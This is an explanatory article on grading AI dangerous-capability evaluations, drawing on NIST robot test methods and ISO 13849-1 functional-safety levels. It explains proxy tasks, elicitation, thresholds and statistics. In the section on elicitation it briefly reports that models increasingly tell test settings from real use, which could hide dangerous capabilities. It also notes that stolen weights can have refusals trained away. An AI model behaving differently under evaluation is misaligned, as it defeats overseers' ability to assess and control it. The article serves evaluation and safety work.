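# Graded Evaluations of Dangerous AI Capabilities

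## Dangerous-capability evaluations and the limits of a pass/fail result

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests how well an AI model can do, or help a person do, work that could cause severe harm, such as producing a biological weapon or breaking into a power company's computers. Developers run these tests on their most capable models, usually before release, and use the results to judge how much protection a model needs. A weak model can be released to everyone with few precautions, while a stronger one may need limits on who can use it and what it will answer. If a model is capable enough, the right response may be to stop development until better protection exists.

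Testers can report the outcome of an evaluation as pass or fail, or as a graded score on a continuous or many-step scale. Engineers in other fields often grade a machine and then compare the result with the grade its job requires. The maker of an industrial robot, for example, states its intended use (the task, users and conditions), and engineers can then use a safety standard to derive a required level, the grade the robot must reach or must not exceed. The AI models that raise the gravest concerns are general-purpose models, which developers supply without one fixed use, so it is much less obvious what grade should count as acceptable.

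### What the tests cover

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) sets out the purpose of dangerous-capability evaluations for Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. An evaluation should establish whether a model is approaching, or has passed, a capability threshold, the level at which stronger safeguards or a halt become necessary. A safeguard is any measure that reduces the chance or the harm of misuse or malfunction, such as restricting access, training the model to refuse harmful requests, or protecting its weights (the numbers, learned in training, that make the model work) against theft. Safeguards can be expensive, slow development and obstruct legitimate users, so a developer wants to know whether a given model needs them. Shah and colleagues leave it to red teams, people who attack the protected model to find weaknesses, to test whether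 the safeguards hold.

Four domains recur in developers' published safety policies. In biology and chemistry, the concern is that a model could help an amateur obtain and use a dangerous agent. In cyber attack, it is that a model could find unknown flaws in software or run an intrusion from start to finish. For autonomous operation, METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do on their own, looks at whether a system could complete substantial harmful tasks without humans being the bottleneck. The fourth domain is AI research, which *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) treats separately because it has no single route to harm. A model that speeds up AI research could make several other dangers worse. Some developers test for more than these four. Google DeepMind's policy, for example, also covers harmful manipulation.

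Measured capabilities are already high in two of the domains. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) reports that models have overtaken PhD-level experts on some biochemical benchmarks, and that new cyber capabilities raised the number of real-world vulnerabilities found in some critical software by over 1,000%.

Some tests are multiple-choice exams. In others, an expert marks the model's written answers, or the model works as an agent, using software tools to carry out a task over many steps. The most laborious tests measure uplift, which is how much better a person performs with the model than the same person, or a similar one, performs without it.

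### Proxy tasks and elicitation

Testers cannot let amateurs build a biological weapon to find out whether a model helps them, so they rely on proxy tasks, which are safe tasks that stand in for the harmful one. Shah and colleagues give the example of checking whether a model can help an amateur pass a multiple-choice test on how to synthesise a pathogen.

Evaluators choose a proxy based on a threat model, an account of who might cause the harm and by what steps. *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), an overview of practice from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI developers, describes a common method in which experts identify the step where would-be attackers usually get stuck and testers check whether the model gets them past it. If that step requires laboratory skill, the test should measure whether novices with the model can carry out laboratory procedures, which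 a biology quiz would not show.

A proxy test can overstate or understate the danger. A model may answer every question about a pathogen and score highly even though the attacker still lacks the materials and facilities. The experts may also have chosen the wrong bottleneck to test, so that a low score misses a real danger. The Forum gives the example of a model that fails a test of devising novel biological threats but helps an attacker in a way that nobody tested.

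The other difficulty is elicitation, which means using prompting, tools, training and computing power to bring out a model's best performance. It can change a result greatly. Shah and colleagues cite work by Glazunov and Brand, who improved performance on a set of cyber-security tests by up to 20 times, partly by giving the model tools and having it reason step by step. Testers also have to remove the effect of safety training. A model that refuses to answer scores badly, but someone who steals the weights can often remove the refusals with a little further training, so developers keep versions with weakened refusals for testing.

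A score can be interpreted only alongside the conditions that produced it. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic papers on AI capabilities, argues that without those details, a claim about a model's capability is only a claim about a testing configuration. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (2026) concludes that a developer should publish its result as a lower bound and disclose how it elicited the performance, because an outsider with better tools or more computing power may elicit stronger performance.

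Researchers have not settled how much effort testers should put into an evaluation. METR suggests asking whether another team could quickly and predictably improve the model's performance on the test tasks. Shah and colleagues consider a stricter rule, that testers put in more effort than an attacker would, but they think it is probably too conservative and leave the question open. Effort alone is not enough, however. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) note in the *International AI Safety Report* that models distinguish test settings from real use more often than they did a year earlier, so a dangerous capability could go undetected before release.

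### Measurement, level and decision

People often speak of "the result" of an evaluation when they could mean any of three things:

- **Measurement.** The model completed 46% of these tasks, with these tools and this computing budget.
- **Level.** Someone compares that figure with a threshold and places the model in a class, such as "below the threshold" or "high risk".
- **Decision.** The developer releases the model, restricts it or halts work on it.

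Turning a test score into a level requires a judgement about how much test performance corresponds to a real increase in danger. *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (2025) shows that even for a single skill, finding flaws in software, the threshold can be a test score, a number of flaws found from a given list, or a description such as "high-school level". It recommends agreeing on the threshold while designing the test, since a dispute at the final assessment does far more damage. The Carnegie Endowment (2024), a think tank, adds criteria for when a threshold is worth setting. A model past it should pose a plausible risk to society if widely deployed without precautions, and those precautions should be demanding, because easy ones need no elaborate commitment.

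Deciding what to do with a model at a given capability level also depends on its safeguards, how it is released and how much risk people will accept. METR distinguishes between keeping a model's weights, using the model internally, deploying it and building a stronger successor. At the same score, some of these could be acceptable and others not. Anterola and colleagues likewise keep their estimates of harm separate from the decision to release.

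A decision may have to be yes or no even when the measurement is graded. A developer either publishes a model's weights or keeps them, and cannot recall them once they are published. The decision may also be due before the evidence is conclusive. Anthropic (2026), the developer of the Claude models, describes this happening in biology. Its models passed most of the tests it could run quickly and easily, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. Nor could it argue strongly from those tests that the risk was high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were also ambiguous, and stronger models exist by the time such trials finish. In cases like this, it applied the stricter safeguards as a precaution while the risk was still uncertain.

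### Four models and one threshold

To see what a pass/fail report leaves out, suppose a developer builds four models in succession and tests each on the same 100 cyber-attack tasks, with the same tools and elicitation effort. The developer has set its capability threshold at 50% of tasks, and a model "passes" if it scores below that.

| Model | Tasks completed | Pass/fail result | Distance from threshold | Gain over previous model |
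|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 8% | Pass | 42 points below | – |
| Second | 22% | Pass | 28 points below | 14 points |
| Third | 46% | Pass | 4 points below | 24 points |
| Fourth | 61% | Fail | 11 points above | 15 points |

The pass/fail column shows three identical passes and then a failure, although by the third model capability has already covered 38 of the 42 points that separated the first model from the threshold. Someone who sees the scores knows, before the fourth model exists, that only four points remain and that the last step between models was 24 points. Work on safeguards should start then, because building them can take months.

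Graded scores also let a developer set a safety buffer, a gap between the score that triggers action and the score judged dangerous. With a trigger at 40%, the third model's score would have triggered preparations. Without graded scores, a developer can still leave a buffer but has to measure it in something other than capability. Shah and colleagues describe buffers in months or in "effective compute", which is roughly the computing power used in training, adjusted for improvements in method.

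If the 100 tasks are independent, chance alone gives the third model's 46% a 95% confidence interval of about 36% to 56%, which includes the threshold. The second model's interval is about 14% to 30%, so its pass is much stronger evidence, a difference the pass/fail column does not show. For a case like the third model's, METR advises repeating the runs until the whole interval lies below the threshold, or else treating the model as above it. Elicitation matters in the same way. A better prompt that added five points would overturn the third model's pass, while the first model would still pass with any gain of less than 42 points.

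Percentage scores, however, depend on how difficulty is distributed across the tasks. If 30 of the tasks happen to be about equally hard, a model that reaches that difficulty gains 30 points almost at once, and the jump from 22% to 46% might reflect the choice of tasks more than the models' abilities. Extrapolating from such scores could be badly misleading. Once models complete nearly every task, a graded score, like a pass mark, no longer distinguishes between them.

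### Who has asked for graded measures

METR made the most explicit request for a graded measure in its 2024 example protocol for testing autonomous capabilities. It wanted a continuous and "evenly-spaced" metric of dangerous capability instead of a single indicator or threshold. Even spacing is meant to ensure that a step of a given size means about the same anywhere on the scale. With such a metric, METR argued, researchers could work out how capability grows with computing power, forecast future scores, state safety buffers in the units of the score, and see how close a developer is to needing particular safeguards. METR's candidate was an early form of the time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long skilled humans take, that a model completes at a stated success rate such as 50%. METR acknowledged that it had not yet verified that the scale behaved as intended.

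Shah and colleagues at Google DeepMind write that evaluations should ideally capture gradual improvement rather than take a "binary pass-fail approach". They suggest defining milestones within a long task so that a model gets credit for partial progress. They still use capability thresholds, matching each to a concrete score, and want forecasts of when a model will reach that score so that safeguards are ready in time.

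Defenders of fixed thresholds want everyone to know in advance which capability triggers which response, as under the if-then commitments that Karnofsky (2024) helped to popularise in *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction*. They also want commitments that outsiders can check, which is why Anterola and colleagues propose common minimum thresholds and a shared way of measuring them, whereas companies now often rely on private tests. METR wanted these things too. Its list of goals includes both the continuous metric and a procedure that a developer can specify ahead of time and an external evaluator can audit.

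## How robot test methods measure capability without a pass mark

Bomb squads, fire services and search teams use remotely operated robots where people would be in danger. Engineers test these response robots on graded scales and let whoever will use the machine decide what score is acceptable, so they have long experience of separating a measurement from the decision it informs. Some of the robot rules have to be reversed before they apply to AI models, because a high score is desirable for a robot but a warning sign in a dangerous-capability evaluation.

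The tests began as a way to help emergency responders choose which robots to buy. One of the tests' creators told Federal News Network, a US news outlet, that responders were buying robots without really knowing what the machines would do, and that the early ones were not ready for the work. In 2005 the US Department of Homeland Security engaged the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal measurement laboratory, to develop a set of tests. According to NIST's *Guide for Evaluating, Purchasing, and Training with Response Robots*, many emergency services already owned robots but had trouble using them, and they found it hard to distinguish the marketing of newer robots from what those robots could do.

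NIST's *Performance of Emergency Response Robots* counts more than 50 tests developed since then for ground robots, drones and aquatic vehicles. ASTM International, a standards organisation, has published more than 20 of them. Robot developers, emergency responders and test administrators have equal representation on the ASTM committee that agrees on their wording.

### A test method and an equipment specification

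An equipment specification sets out what a machine must be or do. It might require a robot to weigh less than 10 kg and to cross rough ground at 20 metres a minute. A test method sets out only how to measure the robot's speed across rough ground. It specifies how to build the ground, run the trial and count the result, but not how fast the robot must go.

NIST's *Ground Robot Tests* states that a specification can lower costs and make equipment compatible but can also hinder innovation. A test method does not constrain the design, so robots with tracks, wheels or legs can attempt the same ramps, and their results can be compared even if different laboratories ran the trials years apart.

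Each method has three main parts:

- **Apparatus:** a cheap, repeatable physical stand-in for a task that users expect the robot to do, such as a flight of stairs or a lane of ramps.
- **Procedure:** a script for the operator and the test administrator.
- **Metric:** a quantity that expresses performance, such as the number of laps completed or the height of an obstacle cleared.

The apparatus serves the same purpose as a proxy task in an AI evaluation. NIST encourages developers to build copies and practise on them. Practising on ramps does little harm to the test's validity, because a robot that learns to cross them has gained a real skill. AI evaluators have to be more careful, since a model trained on the answers to a written test can score highly without the ability the test was meant to measure.

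Each test method isolates one elementary capability, such as climbing, seeing, gripping or keeping radio contact, so a full evaluation usually takes 20 to 30 methods. Most take less than an hour, and a reliable robot can complete the whole set in under a week. NIST chose breadth over depth because robots change quickly and the results soon go out of date.

### One test in detail: crossing a field of ramps

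ASTM International's *Standard Test Method for Evaluating Response Robot Mobility Using Continuous Pitch/Roll Ramp* (E2826, 2020) measures how well a ground robot crosses uneven terrain. The robot drives along a lane of square wooden ramps, each sloping at 15 degrees, which join to form peaks and valleys without sudden steps. It tips forwards, backwards and sideways as it drives, and has to turn around two barriers.

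Before the trial, the tester records the robot's configuration, meaning its exact combination of tracks or wheels, arm, radio, battery and other major parts. Changing the configuration during a trial invalidates the trial. The operator then drives from a separate station, where they cannot see or hear the robot directly and must rely on its cameras, as on a real mission.

The robot follows either a figure-of-eight path, always driving forwards, or a zigzag path, driving forwards one way and in reverse on the way back. One circuit without a fault counts as a successful repetition. A fault occurs if the robot damages the apparatus enough to need repair, leaves the apparatus, or if anyone helps the robot or the operator, even by tightening the safety rope to stop the robot falling. A complete trial has 10 to 30 repetitions and should last 10 to 30 minutes.

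Testers scale the whole lane in proportion to the minimum clear width the robot must pass through, typically 30, 60, 120 or 240 cm. At a clearance of 120 cm, the lane is 2.4 metres wide and at least 7.2 metres long, and each ramp is 60 cm square. The right scale depends on where the robot will work. NIST gives the example of a robot that has to board an aircraft and search between the seats, which should be tested at a narrow scale because the aisle is narrow. Results from different scales are not comparable, nor are results from the two paths.

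ASTM scores a trial on completeness, reliability and efficiency, in that order of importance. NIST's *Maneuvering and Mobility Tests* (2021) shows how to calculate them on the score sheet for a related test of sustained speed. Completeness is the number of successful repetitions. Reliability is that number divided by the number of attempts. Efficiency is an average speed, the distance covered in successful repetitions divided by the time taken. If a robot attempts 30 laps of 15 metres in 30 minutes and completes 27, its completeness is 27, its reliability is 90%, and its efficiency is 13.5 metres a minute (405 metres in 30 minutes). Speed comes last because NIST did not want every trial to become a race, so a robot that finishes all 30 laps slowly ranks above a faster one that fails on three.

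The standard lets user communities decide whether 27 laps or 13.5 metres a minute is good enough: "Different user communities can set their own thresholds of acceptable performance".

ASTM International listed the 2020 edition of the ramp test as active in July 2026. Its *Subcommittee E54.09 on Response Robots*, a list of the committee's standards from May 2026, shows no proposed revision to that test. Six of the 24 published standards on the list are being revised, including the tests on sand and gravel. The tests on stairs, gaps and inclined planes keep their 2011 text, which the committee reapproved in 2020. NIST's *Guide*, from about 2013, remains the fullest account of how the tests fit together, but the current ASTM edition takes precedence for the details of a particular test.

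### What "80% reliability with 80% confidence" means

A robot that crosses the ramps once may have been lucky, so NIST usually asks for enough repetitions to show 80% reliability with 80% confidence. Reliability means the share of repetitions that the robot would complete without a fault if the trial went on forever. The 80% confidence means that a robot whose true reliability is 80% or lower should have no more than a 20% chance of meeting the requirement.

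The score sheet lists three results that are good enough. The last column of the table shows how often a robot that is exactly 80% reliable would do at least as well as each result.

| Repetitions | Faults allowed | Success rate in the trial | Chance for a robot of exactly 80% reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 100% | 10.7% |
| 20 | 1 | 95% | 6.9% |
| 30 | 3 | 90% | 12.3% |

These chances come from the binomial formula, which applies when every repetition has the same risk of a fault and repetitions do not affect one another. With a 20% risk each time, the chance of exactly *k* faults in *n* repetitions is C(*n*, *k*) × 0.2ᵏ × 0.8ⁿ⁻ᵏ, where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways *k* faults can fall among *n* repetitions.

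For ten repetitions without a fault, the formula gives 0.8¹⁰, or 10.7%. For 20 repetitions, either no faults or one fault is acceptable. The chance of no faults is 0.8²⁰, or 1.2%. The chance of one fault is 20 × 0.2 × 0.8¹⁹, or 5.8%, because the fault could fall on any of the 20 repetitions. The unrounded chances add up to 6.9%. For 30 repetitions, the chances of zero, one, two and three faults are 0.1%, 0.9%, 3.4% and 7.9%, which add up to 12.3%.

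Two faults in 20 are too many, even though the robot has succeeded 90% of the time, as it has with three faults in 30. Two faults can fall among 20 repetitions in 190 ways, which adds 190 × 0.2² × 0.8¹⁸, or 13.7%, to the total. A robot that is exactly 80% reliable would therefore have a 20.6% chance of doing this well, just over the limit of 20%. One more successful repetition would bring the result within the limit, because the chance of two or fewer faults in 21 is 17.9%. But the rule uses multiples of ten, so the robot has to go on to 30.

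In practice, a robot that completes its first ten repetitions without a fault can stop there. If it has a fault, it does ten more, and if it has more than one fault in 20, it goes on to 30. A mediocre robot therefore gets three chances to meet the rule, so the overall risk that it does so is higher than any figure in the table. A robot that is exactly 80% reliable has a 19.5% chance of meeting the rule at some stage, which is just inside the limit. A specimen form in NIST's *Guide* labels the same allowances "80% / 85%". If this means 80% reliability with 85% confidence, it is also correct for each length of trial on its own, but not for the three stages together.

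Reliable robots also sometimes fail to meet the rule. Under the same staged procedure, a robot with a true reliability of 90% meets it only about 70% of the time, and one with a true reliability of 95% meets it about 95% of the time. Failing to meet the rule is therefore weak evidence that a robot is unreliable, because the trial may have been too short to show how reliable the robot is.

The 80% success rate serves mostly to establish that a measurement is trustworthy, not to pass or fail the robot. The difficulty of the apparatus is the measure of capability. An administrator can set a hurdle at a certain height, see the robot clear it ten times without a fault, and then raise it. The score is the greatest height that the robot clears reliably. METR's time horizon works the same way, but it uses the length of a task instead of the height of a hurdle and a success rate of 50% instead of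 80%.

Test sponsors, the organisations that commission the trials, can change both the reliability and confidence percentages to suit a mission's tolerance of failure. A robot that fails one time in five may be good enough to look under parked lorries, since it can try again, but a bomb squad may get only one attempt. Higher percentages require many more repetitions. Showing 90% reliability with 90% confidence takes 22 repetitions without a failure, and showing 95% reliability with 95% confidence takes 59.

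An evaluator of dangerous capabilities usually wants to show instead that a model's success rate does not exceed some limit. The same arithmetic works with successes and faults swapped. If a model fails all ten attempts at a task, the evaluator can say with at least 80% confidence that its success rate on that task is below 20%. That limit is far too high for a task with severe consequences. To show a success rate below 1% with 95% confidence, the evaluator would need 299 failures in a row. Even then, the result would apply only to the task and elicitation used in the test.

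### Who operates the robot, and in what configuration

An unskilled operator can lower a good robot's score, so NIST uses an expert chosen by the developer and treats the result as the best the robot can do, and the most a developer should promise. Other operators can then compare their scores on the same robot with the expert's. In an example grading scheme from NIST, a novice reaches up to 39% of the expert's score, a proficient operator 40% to 79%, and an expert 80% or more. For robots that do part of the work themselves, the tester also records how much of the time the operator had to intervene.

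The expert operator serves the same purpose as elicitation in an AI evaluation. NIST can trust a robot maker to send its best operator because a high score helps sell the robot, but an AI developer has less reason to seek a high score if crossing a capability threshold would require costly safeguards. This is another reason for the developer to disclose its elicitation methods, or for someone outside the company to repeat the elicitation.

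NIST also requires the robot to keep one configuration throughout the set of tests. Otherwise a developer could fit a light chassis for the speed trial and a heavy arm for the lifting trial, and advertise a combination of scores that no actual robot can achieve. An arm that helps a robot open doors may make it worse at climbing stairs, and the buyer needs to see both effects. After any change of configuration, the developer should repeat the entire set. If a developer brings a robot back in the same configuration to show an improvement, the robot repeats a smaller selection of tests, such as endurance, radio range and crossing ramps, so that testers can check that it still matches its earlier results.

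ASTM's ramp standard notes that small software changes are hard to track and makes an exception that typically lets testers disregard them. This is reasonable when the result depends mostly on tracks, weight and balance. Copying the exception for AI would be dangerous, because a change to the software around a model can greatly alter the result, as in Glazunov and Brand's tests. An evaluator who applied the configuration rule to a model would have to count the prompts, tools, safety training and computing budget as part of the configuration, and repeat the tests when any of them changed substantially.

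### Missing results and repeated attempts

Developers can abstain from a test. They might do so because the test involves gripping and their robot has no arm, or because they want to try a difficult test without publishing a failure. The form then reads "ABSTAINED", so the buyer knows that the test was available and that the developer chose to leave out the result. If the capability is critical to the buyer's mission, NIST advises treating the test as failed until the robot shows satisfactory performance.

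The two organisations have set slightly different rules for when developers can opt out. ASTM International's *Standard Test Method for Evaluating Emergency Response Robot Capabilities* (2011), a since-replaced edition of a similar ramp test, required developers who wanted to abstain to do so before the trial began. NIST's *Guide* also lets them withhold the data after an unsuccessful trial and attempt a test as many times as they need.

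NIST's version encourages developers to find out what their robots cannot do, but it weakens the statistics. Every trial after the first must run to the full 30 repetitions, and each gives a robot of exactly 80% reliability another 12.3% chance of meeting the rule. The robot's chance of having succeeded at least once is about 29% after two trials and about 38% after three. A buyer who sees only the successful trial would be wrong to attach 80% confidence to it, though the score sheet has a space for the trial number, which offers some warning.

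A buyer who does not know whether a robot can climb stairs should assume that it cannot, because relying on a skill it lacks could ruin a mission. For dangerous capabilities, the cautious assumption is the opposite. If nobody has tested whether a model can help with a biological attack, it should be assumed that it can. Repeated attempts should also be interpreted differently, because an attacker can keep trying and needs only one success. The best of many attempts may therefore be the relevant figure, provided the evaluator reports how many there were.

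### A scale with room at both ends

A test that every robot passes or every robot fails doesn't help anyone choose between them. NIST compares a good method to a measuring stick that is long enough for the weakest and strongest robots and can also separate those in between. Most tests therefore have settings of increasing difficulty. Terrain tests can progress from flat ground to continuous ramps, then to crossing ramps with breaks between them, and then to stepfields, which are uneven arrays of blocks. NIST wants a robot to handle all the standard terrains reliably before anyone sends it into real rubble.

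A search test shows why the choice of metric matters too. Operators drove robots through a maze with 20 targets, and NIST recorded how many targets they found and how many of those they could identify. Ten of the 16 robots in the results found at least 90% of the targets, and none found fewer than 65%. The robots differed much more in the share of found targets that they identified, which ranged from 26% to 100%, with only two robots reaching 90%. A buyer who looked only at the number of targets found would have missed this difference.

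As robots improve, test designers have to add harder tests. NIST, for example, has added terrains made from stacked crates for legged robots. AI evaluators have to do the same much faster, since models can go from failing most of a test to completing nearly all of it within a year or two.

The robot scales only partly meet METR's wish for evenly spaced steps. Within one test the units are physical, so 10 cm of hurdle height is the same distance anywhere on the scale, although the last 10 cm may be much harder to clear than the first. Different terrains can only be ranked by difficulty. Stepfields are harder than crossing ramps, but nobody can say whether that increase in difficulty equals the increase from flat ground to gentle ramps.

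### From scores to a purchase

A buyer chooses tests that represent the robot's mission. NIST suggests giving priority to 5 to 10 of the 20 to 30 tests that describe the whole machine. For each priority test, the buyer sets an objective, which is the performance they want, and a lower limit, below which the robot is unacceptable. The gap between the two gives engineers room to trade one capability against another.

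The Joint Improvised Explosive Device Defeat Organization, a US military body set up to counter roadside bombs, used 27 test methods to specify the reconnaissance robots it wanted to buy. The robots had to be light enough to carry a long way and throw over a wall or through a window. It initially bought about $32 million worth for field testing in Afghanistan. NIST tested eight configurations in this class from seven developers, weighing from 0.5 kg to 7.9 kg.

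For a robot of this kind, NIST's sample list of priorities includes weight, visual acuity at near and far range, inspecting the undersides of vehicles, climbing wet steel stairs at 45 degrees, and radio range, especially beyond the line of sight. A buyer should also watch capabilities such as endurance, reliability and crossing shallow water.

The following example, with invented figures, shows how the limits work.

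| Test | Objective | Lower limit | Robot A | Robot B | Robot C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight | 3 kg | 8 kg | 2 kg | 5 kg | 7.5 kg |
| Steepest stairs climbed | 45° | 35° | Abstained | 40° | 45° |
| Radio range out of sight | 150 m | 75 m | 80 m | 120 m | 60 m |

Robot A is the lightest, but the buyer has to count its missing stair result as a failure. Robot C is the best climber but falls short on radio range. Robot B meets none of the objectives, yet it is the only one above every lower limit. If the buyer could accept a range of 60 metres, Robot C would be an option again, and the buyer would have to weigh the ability to climb steeper stairs against lighter weight and better radio contact. An average score for each robot would have hidden these shortfalls and trade-offs.

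NIST keeps a database of test results for real robots. NIST's *Standard Test Methods For Response Robots* explains that buyers can set a limit and immediately see how many candidates remain. One strict requirement can eliminate several robots that would otherwise suit the mission. The test results don't include prices, so some buyers have asked each developer what it would supply for a fixed sum, such as $100,000, and compared the packages alongside the scores.

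Buyers with different missions can use the same suite of tests by choosing which ones count and where to set the limits. For example, a group of 13 bomb squads and other teams around Washington, DC, wanted robots that could deal with suspicious packages on buses and trains, so it chose 29 tests for larger machines.

Sometimes the suite lacks a test that a mission requires. During one purchase of lightweight robots, the sponsor wanted machines that would survive being thrown, so NIST built a 2.4-metre wall and had people throw the robots over it. After each throw, the robot had to drive around a circle, read hazard labels and, if it had a microphone, pick up spoken numbers. Several developers changed their robots' wheels, drive parts or materials as a result. NIST judged the delivered robots clearly more capable and reliable than those it first tested.

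When the robots arrive, the buyer can have the developer's expert repeat the chosen tests. NIST suggests accepting a robot that scores at least 80% of the original result. If the tested machine averaged 30 metres a minute over the ramps, the delivered one should manage at least 24. This 80% threshold is a check on manufacturing quality and is unrelated to the 80% in the repetition rule.

Buyers have used these tests to specify more than $70 million worth of ground robots, according to NIST. This shows that organisations find the scores useful, but it is not evidence that the scores predict success in the field. NIST expects a robot that fails the chosen tests to fail the mission too, and one that completes them reliably to be much more likely to succeed. This is a reasonable engineering judgement, but NIST does not express it as a measured success rate on real missions. To bring the tests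 closer to field conditions, testers also place the standard apparatus in realistic scenarios, such as a dark building or a bus, and measure how far performance drops.

NIST also recommends considering what existing robots can do when choosing limits. It advises responders against listing ideal requirements, because these often conflict and have led to disappointment, excessive cost or both. If several robots perform near a useful level, NIST suggests that the buyer consider adopting that level as the limit. This suits a buyer who needs the best available tool and will bear most of the consequences if it proves too weak. It would be a poor way to set a limit on danger to other people, because a machine is no safer when all its competitors are equally hazardous.

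## How safety standards set the required level from the risk of the use

A factory robot that fails to stop can kill someone who had no part in choosing it. For machines like this, engineers set the required level by the harm a failure could cause in the intended use. This method is part of functional safety, the branch of engineering for equipment that people rely on for protection, such as the circuit that stops a robot when someone opens the gate to its enclosure.

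Engineers call a protective action of this kind a safety function. *IFA Report 2/2017e* (2017), a guide from the German Social Accident Insurance (DGUV), describes a two-step method for designing one. The designer first works out from the hazard how dependable the safety function must be, then builds the circuit, checks it against that requirement, and improves it until it passes. A hazardous machine can therefore be acceptable if its protection is dependable enough.

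The guide explains ISO 13849-1, a standard for machine controls from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). In a survey of 715 people in 2012 and 2013, 90% used the standard. It gives a method but does not set required levels for particular applications (ISO, 2023). Those levels come from the designer's risk assessment or from a standard for one type of machine.

### Performance levels and safety integrity levels

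ISO 13849-1 has five performance levels, from a (the least dependable) to e (the most), each covering a range of dangerous failures per hour. BSI (2023), the British standards body, defines a dangerous failure as one that prevents a safety function from operating when required, or makes it less likely to operate. A dangerous failure can occur without an accident. For example, if the gate switch on a robot cell breaks, nobody is hurt until someone opens the gate and relies on the robot to stop.

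The bands below come from DGUV, whose newer guide covers the 2023 edition of the standard. The last column converts each band into the average time between failures for a machine that runs continuously.

| Performance level | Dangerous failures per hour | Average time between failures |
|---|---|---|
| a | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 1.1 to 11 years |
| b | 3 × 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 11 to 38 years |
| c | 10⁻⁶ to 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 38 to 114 years |
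| d | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 114 to 1,140 years |
| e | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 1,140 to 11,400 years |

The longest times make sense only for many machines. If 1,140 machines each have a safety function at the weakest end of level e, about one of those functions will fail dangerously each year.

Other industries use the four safety integrity levels (SILs) of IEC 61508, the International Electrotechnical Commission's standard for electrical and electronic safety systems. For functions in frequent or continuous use, each SIL covers a tenfold range of failure rates. SIL 1 covers the same range as performance levels b and c together, SIL 2 matches d, and SIL 3 matches e. Performance level a has no matching SIL, and SIL 4 is for higher risks than those found in machinery.

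IEC 61508 also covers functions that are needed at most once a year, such as an emergency shutdown in a chemical plant. For these, engineers estimate the probability that the function will fail when it is needed. ISO 13849-1 does not cover these functions.

ISO and the IEC began work on a merged standard in 2012 but gave up in 2015. Although the failure rates in their standards correspond, certificates are only partly interchangeable. According to DGUV, a designer working to ISO 13849-1 can use parts developed under the IEC's machinery standard, but a designer working to the IEC standard cannot use complex parts developed under ISO 13849-1. Putting several AI developers on one scale of danger could be similarly difficult, since AI evaluators do not yet have even a common unit.

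### The risk graph

To find the required performance level, a designer can use the risk graph in ISO 13849-1, a decision tree with three questions.

- **Severity.** Would the injury normally heal, or would it be irreversible or fatal? ISO's supporting guidance suggests treating an injury as serious if it keeps someone off work for more than two days.
- **Exposure.** How often, and for how long, are people in the danger zone? Exposure is frequent if someone enters more than once every 15 minutes. It also counts as high if people spend more than a twentieth of the machine's operating time there. Several people taking turns count the same as one person.
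- **Avoidability.** Could someone notice the danger and get away? A part moving faster than 1,000 mm a second, or less than a second to escape, is enough to make avoidance "scarcely possible". Designers also consider the space available, the operator's training and the complexity of the task.

The answers lead to one of the five levels.

| Injury | Exposure | Required level if avoidable | Required level if scarcely avoidable |
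|---|---|---|---|
| Slight | Rare and brief | a | b |
| Slight | Frequent or long | b | c |
| Serious | Rare and brief | c | d |
| Serious | Frequent or long | d | e |

Designers have to answer these questions as if the safety function did not exist. Otherwise they could use the protection to argue that the machine needs little protection. For the same reason, DGUV tells them to disregard any limit that depends on the control system when they judge avoidability. For example, rollers that cannot trap a hand in normal operation could reverse after a control fault and draw the hand in. Designers can take a fence into account because it still works when the electronics fail.

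AI developers follow a similar rule when they test models with weakened refusals. They could also borrow the distinction between dependent and independent protection. Two filters built on the same model may miss the same disguised request, so a developer should be cautious about counting one as a backup for the other.

A designer who can show that a hazardous event is unlikely may lower the required level by one step. Evidence can include a low accident rate on comparable machines, but the required level must not fall below the level those machines already have. DGUV's example is a guillotine that cuts stacks of paper. The operator reaches under the blade in every cycle, could lose a limb and has almost no chance of pulling away, so the graph leads to level e. Accidents on such guillotines are rare, but the existing machines already have level e protection, so their record does not show that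 level d would be enough.

The same caution applies to AI. If nobody has caused a disaster with a well-protected model, that is some evidence that the model and its protections are acceptable together, but very little evidence of what would happen without the protections.

### One robot arm in two cells

Suppose a factory has a large robot arm that moves at 1,500 mm a second and can crush a person. In one cell the arm stands behind a fence. A technician opens the gate twice in an eight-hour shift and spends five minutes inside each time. The safety function is to stop the arm when the gate opens.

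The possible injury is serious. Exposure is rare, because the technician enters twice a shift, far less often than once every 15 minutes, and spends ten minutes inside, less than a twentieth of the shift (24 minutes). At this speed the technician could hardly avoid the arm if it failed to stop. The required level is therefore d.

The factory then moves the arm, unchanged, to an open cell, where a worker puts a new part in front of it every two minutes. A laser scanner has to stop the arm whenever the worker comes too close. Severity and avoidability are the same, but exposure is now frequent, so the required level rises to e. The highest acceptable rate of dangerous failure falls from one per million hours to one per ten million hours.

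| Question | Fenced cell | Shared cell |
|---|---|---|
| Injury | Serious | Serious |
| Exposure | Twice a shift, 10 minutes in total | Every two minutes |
| Avoidable? | Scarcely | Scarcely |
| Required level | d | e |

Programming the arm to move slowly would not bring the shared cell's required level back to d, because that limit depends on the control system. The factory could make the speed limit a safety function with its own required level. It could also remove some of the hazard by installing an arm too weak to cause lasting injury, and the graph would then give a required level of c at most. In functional safety, designers make such changes first and then use protective circuits for the risk that remains.

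### Showing that a safety function reaches its level

A designer has to estimate failure rates far too low to measure by watching one machine, so the calculation starts with data on its components. For each part, designers can use the manufacturer's published average time before a dangerous failure or, if there isn't one, an industry database. DGUV's *Fourth edition of EN ISO 13849-1* (2023) adds that designers may use reliable field data from identical components in similar applications if other sources have no figure.

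A single circuit with an average of 100 years between dangerous failures fails dangerously at a rate of about 1.1 × 10⁻⁶ per hour, which is slightly too high for level d. A designer can improve on this with a second circuit that takes over if the first fails, or with automatic tests that find a fault before anyone needs the function. Two circuits are much less useful if one event, such as overheating, can disable both. Most designs with testing or duplication must therefore score at least 65 out of 100 on a list of precautions against shared causes of failure.

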